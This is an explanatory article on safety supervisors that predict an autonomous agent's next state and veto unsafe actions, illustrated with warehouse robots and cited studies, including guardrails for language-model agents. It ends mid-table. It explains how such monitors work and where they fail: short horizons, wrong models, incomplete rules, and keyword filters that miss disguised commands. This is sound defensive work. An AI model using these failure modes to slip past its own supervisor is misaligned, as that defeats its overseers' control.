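# Safety supervisors that predict the consequences of an agent's actions and block the unsafe ones

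## What a sentinel is and the ideas it rests on

A sentinel is a separate component that checks an autonomous system's actions before the system carries them out. The supervised system, called the primary agent, pursues a task and proposes actions one at a time. It may be a robot, a program that learns to play a game, or a language model that issues commands to a computer. The sentinel predicts the situation each action would lead to and blocks the action if a safety requirement forbids that situation.

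Researchers have built components of this kind under many names, including shield, safety filter, blocker, guardrail and safety supervisor. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward.

### A robot, a floor and a spill

A warehouse robot carries boxes east across an open floor to a loading dock. The floor is a grid of cells, and the robot moves one cell at a time. It stands in cell 6 of the main lane. Someone has spilled oil on cell 7. A ceiling camera records the spill, but the robot steers by a stored map that predates it and shows the lane as clear.

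The state, s, describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to work out what can happen next. In the warehouse, it contains the robot's cell and the list of oily cells. An action, a, is something the agent can do in a state: move north, south, east or west, or wait. A transition is the step from one state to the next, s′. If the outcome is certain, a function f gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a). If the outcome is random, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. The reward, r, is a number the agent receives after each step, say 50 points for a delivery and minus 1 for every move, so that short routes score better. The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy until the total reward is high. These letters are conventional, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*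 (Bista, 2026) also uses s, a, r and π. States, actions, transitions and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

A sentinel also needs the set U of unsafe states. For the robot, U contains every state in which it stands on an oily cell. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) defines such a set and assumes that it stays the same for every task the agent may have to learn. This assumption lets one supervisor serve many tasks, but it does not always hold, because a cleaning robot in the same warehouse has to drive into the oil.

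The robot's description of the world contains less than the true state because it has no entry for oil. Its policy selects moving east as the best action in cell 6. The robot is therefore a hazard-unaware agent, like the one in *The Oversight Game* (2025). That agent's policy was trained on a grid without lava and then frozen. When the researchers later added three lava regions, the policy led the agent straight through all of them.

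### The loop

At every step the sentinel goes through the same cycle.

1. It reads the state. The robot reports cell 6, and the ceiling camera supplies the oil on cell 7.
2. It receives the candidate action, which the robot has proposed but not yet carried out: move east. How much one candidate contains is a design choice. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, defines it as the next unit of behaviour that reaches the guardrail. For a robot arm it may be a short run of motor commands.
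3. It predicts the next state with a world model, a model that takes the current state and an action and returns what follows. Here the model returns "robot in cell 7, oil on cell 7".
4. It tests whether the predicted state belongs to U. It does.
5. It passes the action on to the motors or vetoes it. Here it vetoes.

After the sentinel vetoes an action, the robot must do something else, even if it only waits, and the sentinel must check that this alternative is safe too.

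A person can act as the sentinel in this loop. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a human overseer saw the state and a learning agent's proposed action at each step, and sent a safe action to the environment instead whenever the proposal was catastrophic. The researchers stored every pair of state and action with the human's decision and trained a classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate those decisions. The Blocker then replaced the human. It could also safeguard a different agent from the one that had produced its training data, which is a large part of the appeal of keeping the supervisor separate. The Blocker judged each action directly from the state and the action, without predicting the next state, so it learned what the human would have stopped but had no explicit account of the consequences.

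*WAtcher* (2026), a system for robotic manipulation, makes the prediction explicit. Its policy proposes a chunk of motor commands, and a video model generates the camera frames that would follow. A module named Safe-Guard then uses the current views, the generated frames, the robot's state and the commands to compute risk scores between 0 and 1, one for each command and one for the whole chunk. Safe-Guard uses none of the policy's internal features, but it is only partly separate from the policy because it relies on the policy's video model, which the policy also uses to choose its actions. If the video model omits the oil from its frames, the policy and its supervisor will probably both make mistakes. The warehouse sentinel avoids this problem because it has its own camera.

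### The veto rule

When each action has one certain outcome, the rule is short:

veto a in state s if f(s, a) ∈ U.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a close formal counterpart to a sentinel. Its monitor returns "true" for an action if and only if a written model of safe control permits the step from the current state to the resulting one. In the paper's example, the monitor always permits braking but permits acceleration only if it passes a test.

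Real floors are less obliging. Suppose that a thin film of oil has reached the edge of cell 6. If the robot now turns north to go round the spill, it gets there with probability 0.97, and with probability 0.03 its wheels slide and it ends up on cell 7. No possible outcome is certain, so the sentinel adds up the probabilities of all the unsafe ones and compares the sum with a threshold δ:

veto a in state s if P(s′ ∈ U | s, a) > δ.

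The sentinel allows the turn north with δ = 0.05 but vetoes it with δ = 0.01. The rule for outcomes known with certainty is a special case, because the probability is then either 0 or 1 and any threshold below 1 gives the same verdict.

The choice of δ sets the balance between false blocks, where the supervisor vetoes an action that would have been safe, and missed hazards, where it lets an unsafe action through. A low threshold produces more false blocks and fewer missed hazards. At δ = 0.01, the supervisor may block every route around the oil, even though 97 in 100 turns would have gone well.

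Small permitted risks also add up. If the sentinel passes n actions in a row, each with a risk of at most δ, the probability of at least one accident can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 100 actions, this is 63 per cent if δ = 0.01 and almost 10 per cent if δ = 0.001. Safety requirements tend to limit the total risk. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021), on a cell where a worker and a robot share a spot welder, states its requirements in the form "the probability of an accident is less than a given bound". To keep the total risk of 100 actions below 1 per cent, the threshold for each action has to be about 0.0001. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) instead uses the probability of ever reaching a bad state, which covers dangers more than one step away. An action can lead to a state that is harmless in itself but from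 which harm can no longer be avoided, and a sentinel that checks only the next state will allow that action.

### Prediction, definition and power

The veto depends on a correct prediction, a correct definition of "unsafe" and the ability to stop the action. Any one of these can fail even if the other two do not.

The simplest way for a prediction to fail is to start from a wrong state. If a tall shelf hides the spill in cell 7 from the camera, even a flawless model of the robot's motion will predict that the cell is dry. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, describes a similar case in which a system's internal state loses an obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. The review distinguishes errors of state from errors of dynamics, and the two need different repairs. Another camera would help with the hidden spill but not with a model that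 underestimates how far a loaded robot slides.

A sentinel can predict perfectly and still allow an unsafe action if its definition of unsafe is incomplete. Suppose the warehouse's list of unsafe states covers only collisions with people and shelves. The sentinel correctly predicts that the robot will stand in oil, but allows the action because the list doesn't mention oil. Stating the rules precisely is also hard. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, gave language models household safety rules in plain English and asked for the same rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold. GPT-5.5 produced a formula logically equivalent to the reference in 71.4 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 76.4 per cent. A supervisor that enforced one of the remaining formulas would enforce a different rule from the one its owner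 intended.

Some of the rules in that test, such as "If the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off," do not describe unsafe states. A veto can enforce "Never have liquid next to electronics" by blocking any action that would lead to that state, but no single action breaks the stove rule, because the cook can always turn the stove off later. To make such a rule enforceable, a designer has to add a deadline and put a timer into the state, so that the sentinel can treat "stove on for more than an hour" as an unsafe state.

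A sentinel's power to stop an action depends on how the system is built. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a mechanism for language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a command line or a mail program. A hook in the surrounding software holds every call until a decision comes back. Because the hook sits outside the model, an attacker who gets the model to request a harmful call still has to get past the check. In the warehouse, the equivalent is a switch between the robot's computer and its motors. A sentinel that sends its veto by radio has less power, because the robot may reach the oil before the message arrives.

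Even a perfect switch can block only the actions that pass through it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes events that the supervisor can refuse, such as the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes, from uncontrollable events, which happen regardless. A forklift shoving the robot into cell 7 is an uncontrollable event. In the paper, the supervisor allows an action only if it leads into a set of safe states that no uncontrollable event can force the system out of. The robot must therefore keep some distance from the oil whenever forklifts are around, and positions too close to the oil also count as unsafe.

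### Alarms, penalties and filters

An alarm can use the same forecast as a sentinel and still protect less. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) sets up both arrangements for language-model agents. In the "Prediction-Informed" arrangement, which is an alarm, the agent decides whether to request a forecast and may go ahead regardless of the result. In the "Prediction-Constrained" arrangement, which is a sentinel, a guard intercepts the candidate action. A blocked action does not run, and every revised version needs a new assessment. Other alarms respond only after harm has occurred. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for grading agents' capabilities, makes detecting such harm its lowest tier of safety evaluation, for instance detecting that a humanoid robot has left its permitted area.

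Alarms have the advantage that nobody has to wait for them. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare a listener that receives copies of messages with a checkpoint that every message must pass. The listener adds no delay but cannot block a message before it is delivered. The checkpoint can block messages, but it delays each one while it runs. In their measurements on a laptop, inspection by a language model took several seconds per message, which may be tolerable for e-mail, but a moving robot would need a much faster check.

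A penalty changes the agent's incentives but doesn't block any of its actions. The designer subtracts points whenever the robot enters oil and relies on it to learn to stay out. Going round cell 7 takes two extra moves, each of which loses one point, so if the penalty for oil is only one point, the policy with the highest total reward drives through it. With a penalty of 20 points, going round is better, but an agent that learns by trial and error discovers the penalty only by entering the oil, probably more than once.

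*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a simulated grid, where agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Some agents trained with the penalty alone, while others also had a supervisor that removed risky actions from their choices. Averaged over five runs, the agents without a supervisor reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training. The supervised agents earned high rewards early on and had only a small number of violations. However, the supervisor had the advantage of an exact model of the grid, and no such model exists for a real setting like a warehouse.

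Filters that judge an action by its form compare the wording of a command with a list of forbidden patterns. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a software framework for agents, includes one called "DangerousCommandHook". Such a filter is fast, needs no world model and is often good enough, since a command to erase an entire disk is nearly always a mistake. But it cannot detect the danger in the warehouse, where "move east" is an ordinary command and only the oil makes it dangerous. Similarly, the same computer command to delete a folder is routine if a copy exists and disastrous if it does not. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a rival product, adds that keyword rules miss disguised commands and harm that builds up over several steps. Gosmar and Dahl's figures also show the weakness of fixed rules, though for messages rather than actions. On 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks, fixed rules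 alone reached an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 would mean that they caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Inspection of the content by a language model reached 0.86.

### Other uses of the word

"Sentinel" has no settled meaning in this field. Dellarocas and Klein (2000), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, used "sentinel agents" for programs that monitor messages between other programs, periodically check that those programs are still running, and start a diagnosis when something looks wrong. Gosmar and Dahl's Sentinel Agents also monitor messages between agents, but to detect attacks and false claims. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a detector of abnormal behaviour in groups of agents. Zhan and colleagues use the name for a framework that tests household robots and other embodied agents in simulation, and *SENTINEL-RL*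 (2026) describes an assistant for computer-security analysts.

The closest match is *The Sentinel System* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It proposes an external layer that rates an agent's proposed actions for risk and then allows, modifies or blocks them. According to the abstract, the layer bases its rating on how the agent's behaviour has developed over a sequence of steps. The abstract does not mention predicting the state an action would lead to.

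## How far ahead the supervisor must look

A second warehouse robot is driving straight at a wall 2.4 m away. It moves at 2 m/s, braking slows it by 1 m/s every second, and every half second it chooses between holding its speed and braking. A robot with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 2 m here, so this robot can still stop 0.4 m short of the wall if it brakes now.

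Now it proposes to hold its speed for one more step. The sentinel predicts that the robot will then be 1.4 m from the wall. That state is permitted, so a sentinel that checks only the next state allows the action. But the robot needs 2 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at 1.1 m/s, about 1.4 s after the start.

| Time | Action in the last half second | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Margin |
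|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 2.4 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 s | hold speed | 1.4 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m | −0.6 m |
| 1.0 s | brake | 0.525 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | −0.6 m |
| 1.5 s | brake | −0.1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m | −0.6 m |

(The last row shows where the robot would be if the wall were not there.)

A two-step check also passes the fatal action, because after one step of holding and one of braking the robot is still half a metre from the wall. It hits the wall in the third step. The one-step sentinel first vetoes an action at 1.0 s, when holding and braking both lead to a collision and no safe action remains. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes such delayed danger as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

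### Doomed states

The robot at 0.5 s is in a doomed state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such states "irrecoverable". A state is irrecoverable if it is outside the unsafe set U but every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads into U. Whether a state is doomed depends on the whole state, including the robot's speed. At 1.4 m from the wall and 2 m/s the robot is doomed, but at the same distance and 1 m/s it needs only half a metre to stop.

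A designer can usually list the unsafe states, such as a robot hitting a wall. Doomed states, from which the system can no longer avoid an unsafe one, are harder to list because they depend on how the system moves. Worn brakes, for example, add doomed states without changing which states are unsafe. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the engineer only for the unsafe states, and they use prediction to find the doomed ones.

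The states that are neither unsafe nor doomed form the largest set from which an agent can remain safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, build this set from control-invariant sets. A set is control-invariant if every state in it has at least one action that leads to a state in the same set, so an agent inside can stay there forever. The union of two control-invariant sets that avoid U is also control-invariant and avoids U. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one, which Wang and colleagues call the maximal safe set and other writers call the viability kernel. For the robot and the wall, it contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/2b.

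Some systems have no doomed states. The robot on the grid of cells could wait in any dry cell indefinitely, so a one-step check was enough until the forklift was introduced. Momentum creates doomed states, and so do processes that continue regardless of what the agent does next. To illustrate the effect of momentum, Wang and colleagues computed the maximal safe set for a small car on a race track at several speeds, with the car pointing in a fixed direction. As the speed rose, the set shrank inwards from the edges of the track, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

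### The safety value function

A sentinel that knows the maximal safe set can check only one step ahead, as long as it tests the predicted state against that set and not just against U. It can use the safety value function for this test.

The function starts from a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative if s is unsafe and zero or positive otherwise. The distance to the wall will do. The value V(s) is the best worst moment that the agent can arrange from s onwards:

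V(s) = max over action sequences of [ min over times t of ℓ(sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state after t steps. Each sequence of actions has a moment at which the margin is smallest, and V(s) is the largest of these smallest margins. If V(s) is zero or more, some sequence keeps the agent out of U for good. If V(s) is negative, no sequence does, and s is either doomed or already unsafe.

Nobody can try out every infinite sequence, but the value satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead. It is a Bellman equation, which means that it defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

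V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

Here V(f(s, a)) is the value of the state that action a leads to, and maxₐ V(f(s, a)) is the highest such value over all actions. The worst moment is either now, when the margin is ℓ(s), or later, when the agent can do no better than maxₐ V(f(s, a)), and the outer minimum takes the worse of the two. The usual Bellman equation in reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large reward tomorrow can make up for a loss today. With a minimum, nothing that happens after a path goes through the wall can raise that path's value.

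For the robot, V is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, given in the last column of the table. From the start, braking leads to a state with V = 0.4, and holding speed leads to one with V = −0.6. The equation gives min{2.4, max{0.4, −0.6}} = 0.4, so the start is safe, but only because the robot can brake.

The veto rule follows directly:

veto a in state s if V(f(s, a)) < 0.

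Holding speed gives −0.6, so the sentinel blocks it at the start, while the robot can still stop. Wang and colleagues give this rule for systems with an exact model, and *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sign test for robots whose world model learned from camera images. If V(s) is zero or more, the equation implies that at least one action leads to a state whose value is also zero or more. Under this rule, an agent that starts in the maximal safe set therefore always has a permitted action, and the action with the highest value can serve as the fallback.

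To see the effect of a limited horizon, we can start with V₀ = ℓ and apply the right-hand side of the same equation repeatedly, so that Vₖ accounts for the next k steps. For the state at 0.5 s, V₀ is 1.4, V₁ is 0.525, V₂ is −0.1, and the value stays at −0.6 from V₄ onwards. It first becomes negative at V₂, which corresponds to the third step if we count the candidate action. Vₖ never rises as k grows, so a supervisor that looks too few steps ahead can only mistake doomed states for safe ones.

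So far, each action has had one certain outcome. If the brakes or the floor can vary, a designer can treat the variation as an opponent that always picks the worst case, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If the brakes can slow the robot at anywhere from 0.8 to 1 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is 2.5 m, and the robot's starting state already has a value of −0.1. Agrawal and colleagues instead average the value over the possible next states, which is less cautious and can hide a rare disaster. An action that leads to a value of 0.4 with probability 0.97 and −0.6 with probability 0.03 has an average value of 0.37, so the supervisor allows it.

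There is also a difficulty with learning V from samples. The update in the equation is not a contraction, meaning that it does not shrink the gap between two rival estimates by a fixed factor each time, so repeated updates need not settle on one answer. The usual repair is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, and notes that the solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. When γ is below 1, the solution is too optimistic because it gives some weight to the present margin even if failure is unavoidable. In the braking example, the doomed state at 0.5 s has a discounted value of −0.25 with γ = 0.9, so the supervisor still blocks the action. With γ = 0.8 the value is +0.06, and the supervisor allows the fatal action. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi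 Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the discounted version a good approximation rather than an exact solution. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update whose only solution is the exact value function, and reports close agreement with conventional numerical solutions.

### Searching further ahead

The most direct remedy for a short horizon is to lengthen it. The sentinel simulates the candidate action followed by every possible continuation, and allows the action if at least one continuation stays out of U for all H steps.

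This works if a doomed agent reaches an unsafe state within the supervisor's horizon. Thomas and colleagues assume that it always does so within some number of steps, H\*, and they point out that for a car H\* is at most the time it takes to stop. From 2 m/s the warehouse robot stops in 2 s, or four steps, so a horizon of five (the candidate action plus four more) catches every doomed state at that speed. At 4 m/s the same brakes need 4 s, or eight steps, so the horizon must be nine.

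Looking further ahead takes more computation. If the agent can choose from n actions at each step, a supervisor that looks H steps ahead has up to nᴴ sequences to simulate. Two actions and five steps make only 32 sequences. A controller for the Atari 2600 games console offers 18 actions, which make about 1.9 million sequences over five steps and 3.6 trillion over ten.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life and not letting a gun overheat, and tested agents trained with five well-known learning methods. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. The researchers then added a bounded-prescience shield, which runs the game's own emulator forward before each move and forbids any action that has no safe continuation over a fixed number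 of steps, H. The shield's predictions are exact because the emulator runs the game itself, but few supervisors can predict consequences exactly.

The shield avoids most of the nᴴ simulations by first simulating only the agent's own next moves and exploring alternatives if those lead to a violation. Unsafe states are rare in most games, so the agent's own moves are usually safe.

With H = 5 and no further training, the shield made two of the agents satisfy all the properties that the researchers classed as shallow. A property is shallow if a safe way out still existed at most 10 frames before any violation. The overheating gun is an example, since not firing is safe right up to the last frame. But 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for one of these agents, and 21 for the other, with or without the shield. Bowling illustrates why the shield didn't help. A ball that misses all the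 pins left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier, and searching that far ahead is impractical. Once the ball is rolling the wrong way, every action leads to a miss, so the shield finds no safe path and returns control to the agent's original policy.

A longer horizon also makes the supervisor depend more on the accuracy of its model. When the model is learned, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors grow from step to step. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking robots and found that 10 worked slightly better, though they used the predictions to penalise the agent in training, not to veto its actions. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) keeps the simulation short and uses a safety critic, a learned estimate of risk, to account for what happens after the simulation ends.

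### Ending in a recoverable state

The sentinel can also keep its search short by requiring the simulated path to avoid U and to end in a state from which a known manoeuvre is certain to keep the agent safe.

Braking is the standard example. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes a wheeled rover with a simple backup controller that brakes as hard as possible. This controller can prevent a collision from any state in which the stopping distance v²/2b, where v is speed and b is braking deceleration, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. These states are called its recoverable region. The supervisor predicts one step ahead and switches to the brakes if the proposed action would take the rover out of the region. For the warehouse robot, this check takes a single subtraction. The 1.4 m to the obstacle minus the 2 m stopping distance is negative, so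 the supervisor blocks the action.

If no formula describes the region, the sentinel can simulate the manoeuvre. It simulates the candidate action for one step, then the fallback policy for a fixed time. It allows the action if the whole path stays out of U and ends in a set of states in which the fallback policy can keep the agent indefinitely, such as standing still in a free spot. This takes one simulated path per candidate instead of nᴴ.

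With this check, ending the simulation too early causes false blocks, whereas in a plain search it causes missed hazards. If the sentinel simulates only 1 s of braking from 2 m/s, the robot is still moving at the end, so the test fails even in an empty hall. False blocks are usually the better mistake for a safety device, but they can stop an agent from doing its job.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot that had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall, and the fallback policy drove the robot there. One of their supervisors, model predictive shielding, checked at each step whether the robot could carry on for a tenth of a second and then still reach the pocket. It kept the robot safe but let the original controller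 act in only 55 per cent of steps, and the robot never reached its goal because it kept retreating to the pocket.

The problem was that the supervisor tested only an immediate retreat, which fails from some positions where the robot could safely drive on for a few seconds and take refuge later. A second supervisor, gatekeeper, tries many times for switching from the plan to the retreat and looks for the latest one that works. It let the controller act without interference in 87.5 per cent of steps, and the robot reached the goal. The search took about 11 ms per decision, against 1.3 ms for the simpler check, but the difference disappeared when the researchers tested the switching times in parallel. These are averages over five simulated runs with an accurate model, so the contrast between the two designs matters more than the exact percentages.

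A good search over switching times cannot make up for a poor fallback. If the wall were a narrow pillar, a robot 1.4 m away might be able to steer round it, but a supervisor whose only fallback is braking in a straight line would still block the approach.

### Computing the values in advance

In the third remedy, the designer computes V for every state before the robot starts and stores the results. The supervisor then needs only one prediction and one look-up per candidate action. The horizon is unlimited, and the supervisor blocks as little as safety allows, because the stored values define the whole maximal safe set, not just the part that one manoeuvre can reach.

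The preparation takes a lot of computation. The usual method lays a grid over the state space and repeats the Bellman update at every grid point until the values stop changing. Wang and colleagues' car has a state of five numbers (two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn), and their grid for a 6 m by 4 m track had about 159 million points. A sixth number with 50 grid values would raise that to about 8 billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six numbers, far fewer than are needed to describe a humanoid robot or a camera image.

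Hand-designed formulas avoid the grid, but they can certify unsafe states as safe. One formula that Wang and colleagues tried on the same car left out the limits on acceleration and steering. It certified many states from which the real car could not stay on the track. Learned approximations of V scale to larger problems but are not guaranteed to be exact.

Stored values also go out of date. They hold for one set of unsafe states and one model of motion, so if someone moves a shelf, the designer has to compute them again. A supervisor that simulates at run time can use the new position. Agrawal and colleagues reduce this weakness by making the forbidden situation an input to the value function. The user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid, and the filter adapts to it without retraining.

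### A predictive shield for Dyna-Q

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) combines these remedies, using a precomputed safe set to guarantee safety and a short look-ahead to choose well among the safe actions. Dyna-Q is a learning method that keeps a table Q(s, a) of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it from both real and simulated steps.

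The researchers assume there is already a safety controller that supplies, for each state it covers, at least one action that leads only to covered states. The shield works in four stages.

1. It simulates the agent's preferred actions for the next N steps. If they all stay within the states that the safety controller covers, the agent proceeds.
2. If they do not, the shield copies the part of the Q table that concerns nearby states.
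3. It simulates many steps in this neighbourhood, replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, and updates the copy with the results. The copy thus comes to reflect how well each action pays off once the shield has intervened.
4. The agent chooses an action from the updated copy, with an occasional random choice, and the shield checks that action once more before the agent carries it out.

The tests used grids of 6 by 6 and 7 by 7 cells. The agent learned its route on one version of a grid, and the researchers then changed the grid without retraining the agent. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. Without a shield, the agent followed its old route and collided in both tests. The table gives averages over several starting cells. A path length of 1 is the shortest possible.

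| Method | Path length, new obstacles | Seconds per step | Path length, closed gate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that replaces unsafe actions with "stop" | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Dyna-Q retrained on the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
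| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

A horizon of one step (N = 1) was enough to get around the new obstacles. The agent went in a loop with N = 0. With N = 2 it found routes about 1.5 per cent shorter than with N = 1, but took 50 per cent longer over each step. At the gate, waiting worked best because the gate happened to open soon. If it had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, a detour would have been quicker, but the stopping shield would have kept the agent waiting.

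The safety controller keeps the agent safe whatever the value of N, which is why the agent with N = 0 got stuck but did not crash. The short horizon only had to find a good route among actions already known to be safe. Without the controller, looking one step ahead would not be enough to keep the agent safe, as the example of the robot in front of the wall shows.

Jin and colleagues present the changed grids as a model of the shift from simulation to reality, and report that their shield handles this shift without further training. But both grids were simulated, and the safety controller had correct information about the changed one, so only the agent's knowledge was out of date. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a supervisor with correct information can protect an agent trained in a different environment. It does not test what happens when the supervisor's own model is wrong.

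The researchers also explain why the method does not extend easily to moving obstacles. To keep its guarantee, the shield would have to treat every cell an obstacle might reach as occupied. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of either grid. Looking further ahead would leave the agent with almost nowhere to go.

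## How a supervisor learns to predict harm

The supervisor for Atari games ran the game's own emulator, and the one for Dyna-Q had a correct map of every obstacle. A warehouse supervisor starts with neither, so someone has to provide a model that predicts, for example, that a robot moving east from cell 6 will end up on oil. A designer can write a simulator by hand, train a world model on recorded experience, or train a safety critic, which estimates the risk directly. The choice determines what data the designer needs and what an engineer can inspect after a veto.

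| Source of prediction | What the designer must supply | What an engineer can inspect after a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built simulator | A description of the objects, their motion and the robot's controller, plus accurate positions at run time | The whole predicted course of events |
| Learned world model | Recorded observations and actions, with labels that mark unsafe states | The imagined futures, if the model can turn them back into images |
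| Safety critic | Recorded transitions, with the same kind of labels | A risk score |

### A simulator written by hand

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator they called a "consequence engine". According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, it contains models of the robot and its surroundings, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. Every half second, the engine loaded the current positions of everything in the arena, simulated about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each, and scored how dangerous each outcome was. It could simulate 300 seconds in that time because the simulation program ran about 600 times faster than real time.

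The engine runs alongside the robot's controller. An article on Robohub compares it to a governor, which blocks bad actions and leaves the rest to the controller.

The researchers tested the engine in an arena of 2.2 m by 1.8 m with a virtual hole 60 cm square. In the first trial, robot A had a goal on the far side of the hole, and its normal steering would have taken it straight into the hole. The engine penalised every action that it predicted would end in the hole, and the robot went round it in every run.

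The second trial added robot H as a stand-in for a person. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The engine simulated both H and A, and a rule gave priority to actions that reduced the danger to H. In every run, A drove into H's path, and H's own collision avoidance turned H away from the hole. Here the engine did more than rule out actions as a sentinel does, because it also steered A towards a rescue.

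In the third trial, two such robots headed for the hole from equal distances. The blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports that A rescued one of them in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A had enough time to save at least one robot in each run, but it sometimes started towards one, turned to the other, and reached neither. Winfield (2025) attributes this "dithering" to the half-second cycle, which lets the robot change its decision each time the engine runs. The predictions were good enough, but nothing in the system made A keep to a choice.

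The engine needed no training data, but it needed a lot of prepared information. An external tracking system measured the robots' positions, the researchers told A where the hole was, and the simulation ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. The world model was fixed in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in its environment. In the warehouse, a consequence engine would predict the slide on the oil only after someone added the oil to the simulation.

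### Imagined futures

A learned world model gets its physics from experience. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, a method in which the supervisor uses such a model. "Latent" refers to the compressed state in which the model makes its predictions. In one test, an image of 12,288 numbers is compressed to a latent state of 230, which takes much less computation to simulate than whole images.

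When the agent proposes an action, the shield takes these steps.

1. An encoder combines the current observation with a summary of earlier ones to produce the latent state.
2. The world model takes the latent state and the candidate action and samples a possible next latent state.
3. The agent's own policy chooses the next action from there, with a little random noise, and the model samples the state after that. This continues for H steps.
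4. A classifier labels every imagined state as safe or unsafe. One unsafe state is enough to make the whole future a violation.
5. The shield repeats the simulation N times and calculates the share of futures that contain a violation. If the share exceeds a threshold, it vetoes the action.

For their grid world, He and colleagues report using 20 futures of two steps each and a threshold of 0.15. The shield blocks an action if 4 of the 20 futures contain a violation, a share of 0.2, but allows it if only 3 do, because a share of 0.15 doesn't exceed the threshold.

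The Atari shield allowed an action if at least one continuation was safe, whereas latent shielding estimates how often the agent would reach an unsafe state if it kept following its usual policy. Latent shielding can therefore block an action even when a more careful policy could easily avoid harm afterwards, if the agent usually wouldn't. But it concentrates its computation on the most likely futures, which lets it look further ahead.

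The training data consist of observations, actions, rewards and a label for each step that records whether the agent broke the safety rule. The world model learns to reconstruct the observations and to predict the rewards, the next latent state and the violation labels. Nobody has to write down how the environment works, but something must recognise violations when they happen, and the agent has to commit some before the model can learn to predict them.

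If the classifier starts out labelling every state unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the labels. He and colleagues therefore left the shield off at first and switched it on in stages. In the grid world it was off for 10 episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second one, and permanently on after 30. Agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start.

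The researchers tested the shield on grids with forbidden squares and on a car that has to stop as close as possible to the edge of a cliff. The car's controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. They compared the shield with an unshielded agent and with a bounded-prescience shield, which had access to the real simulation. The figures are averages over five trained agents.

| Environment | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | Shield with real simulation | Violations during training: no shield | Latent shield |
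|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 |
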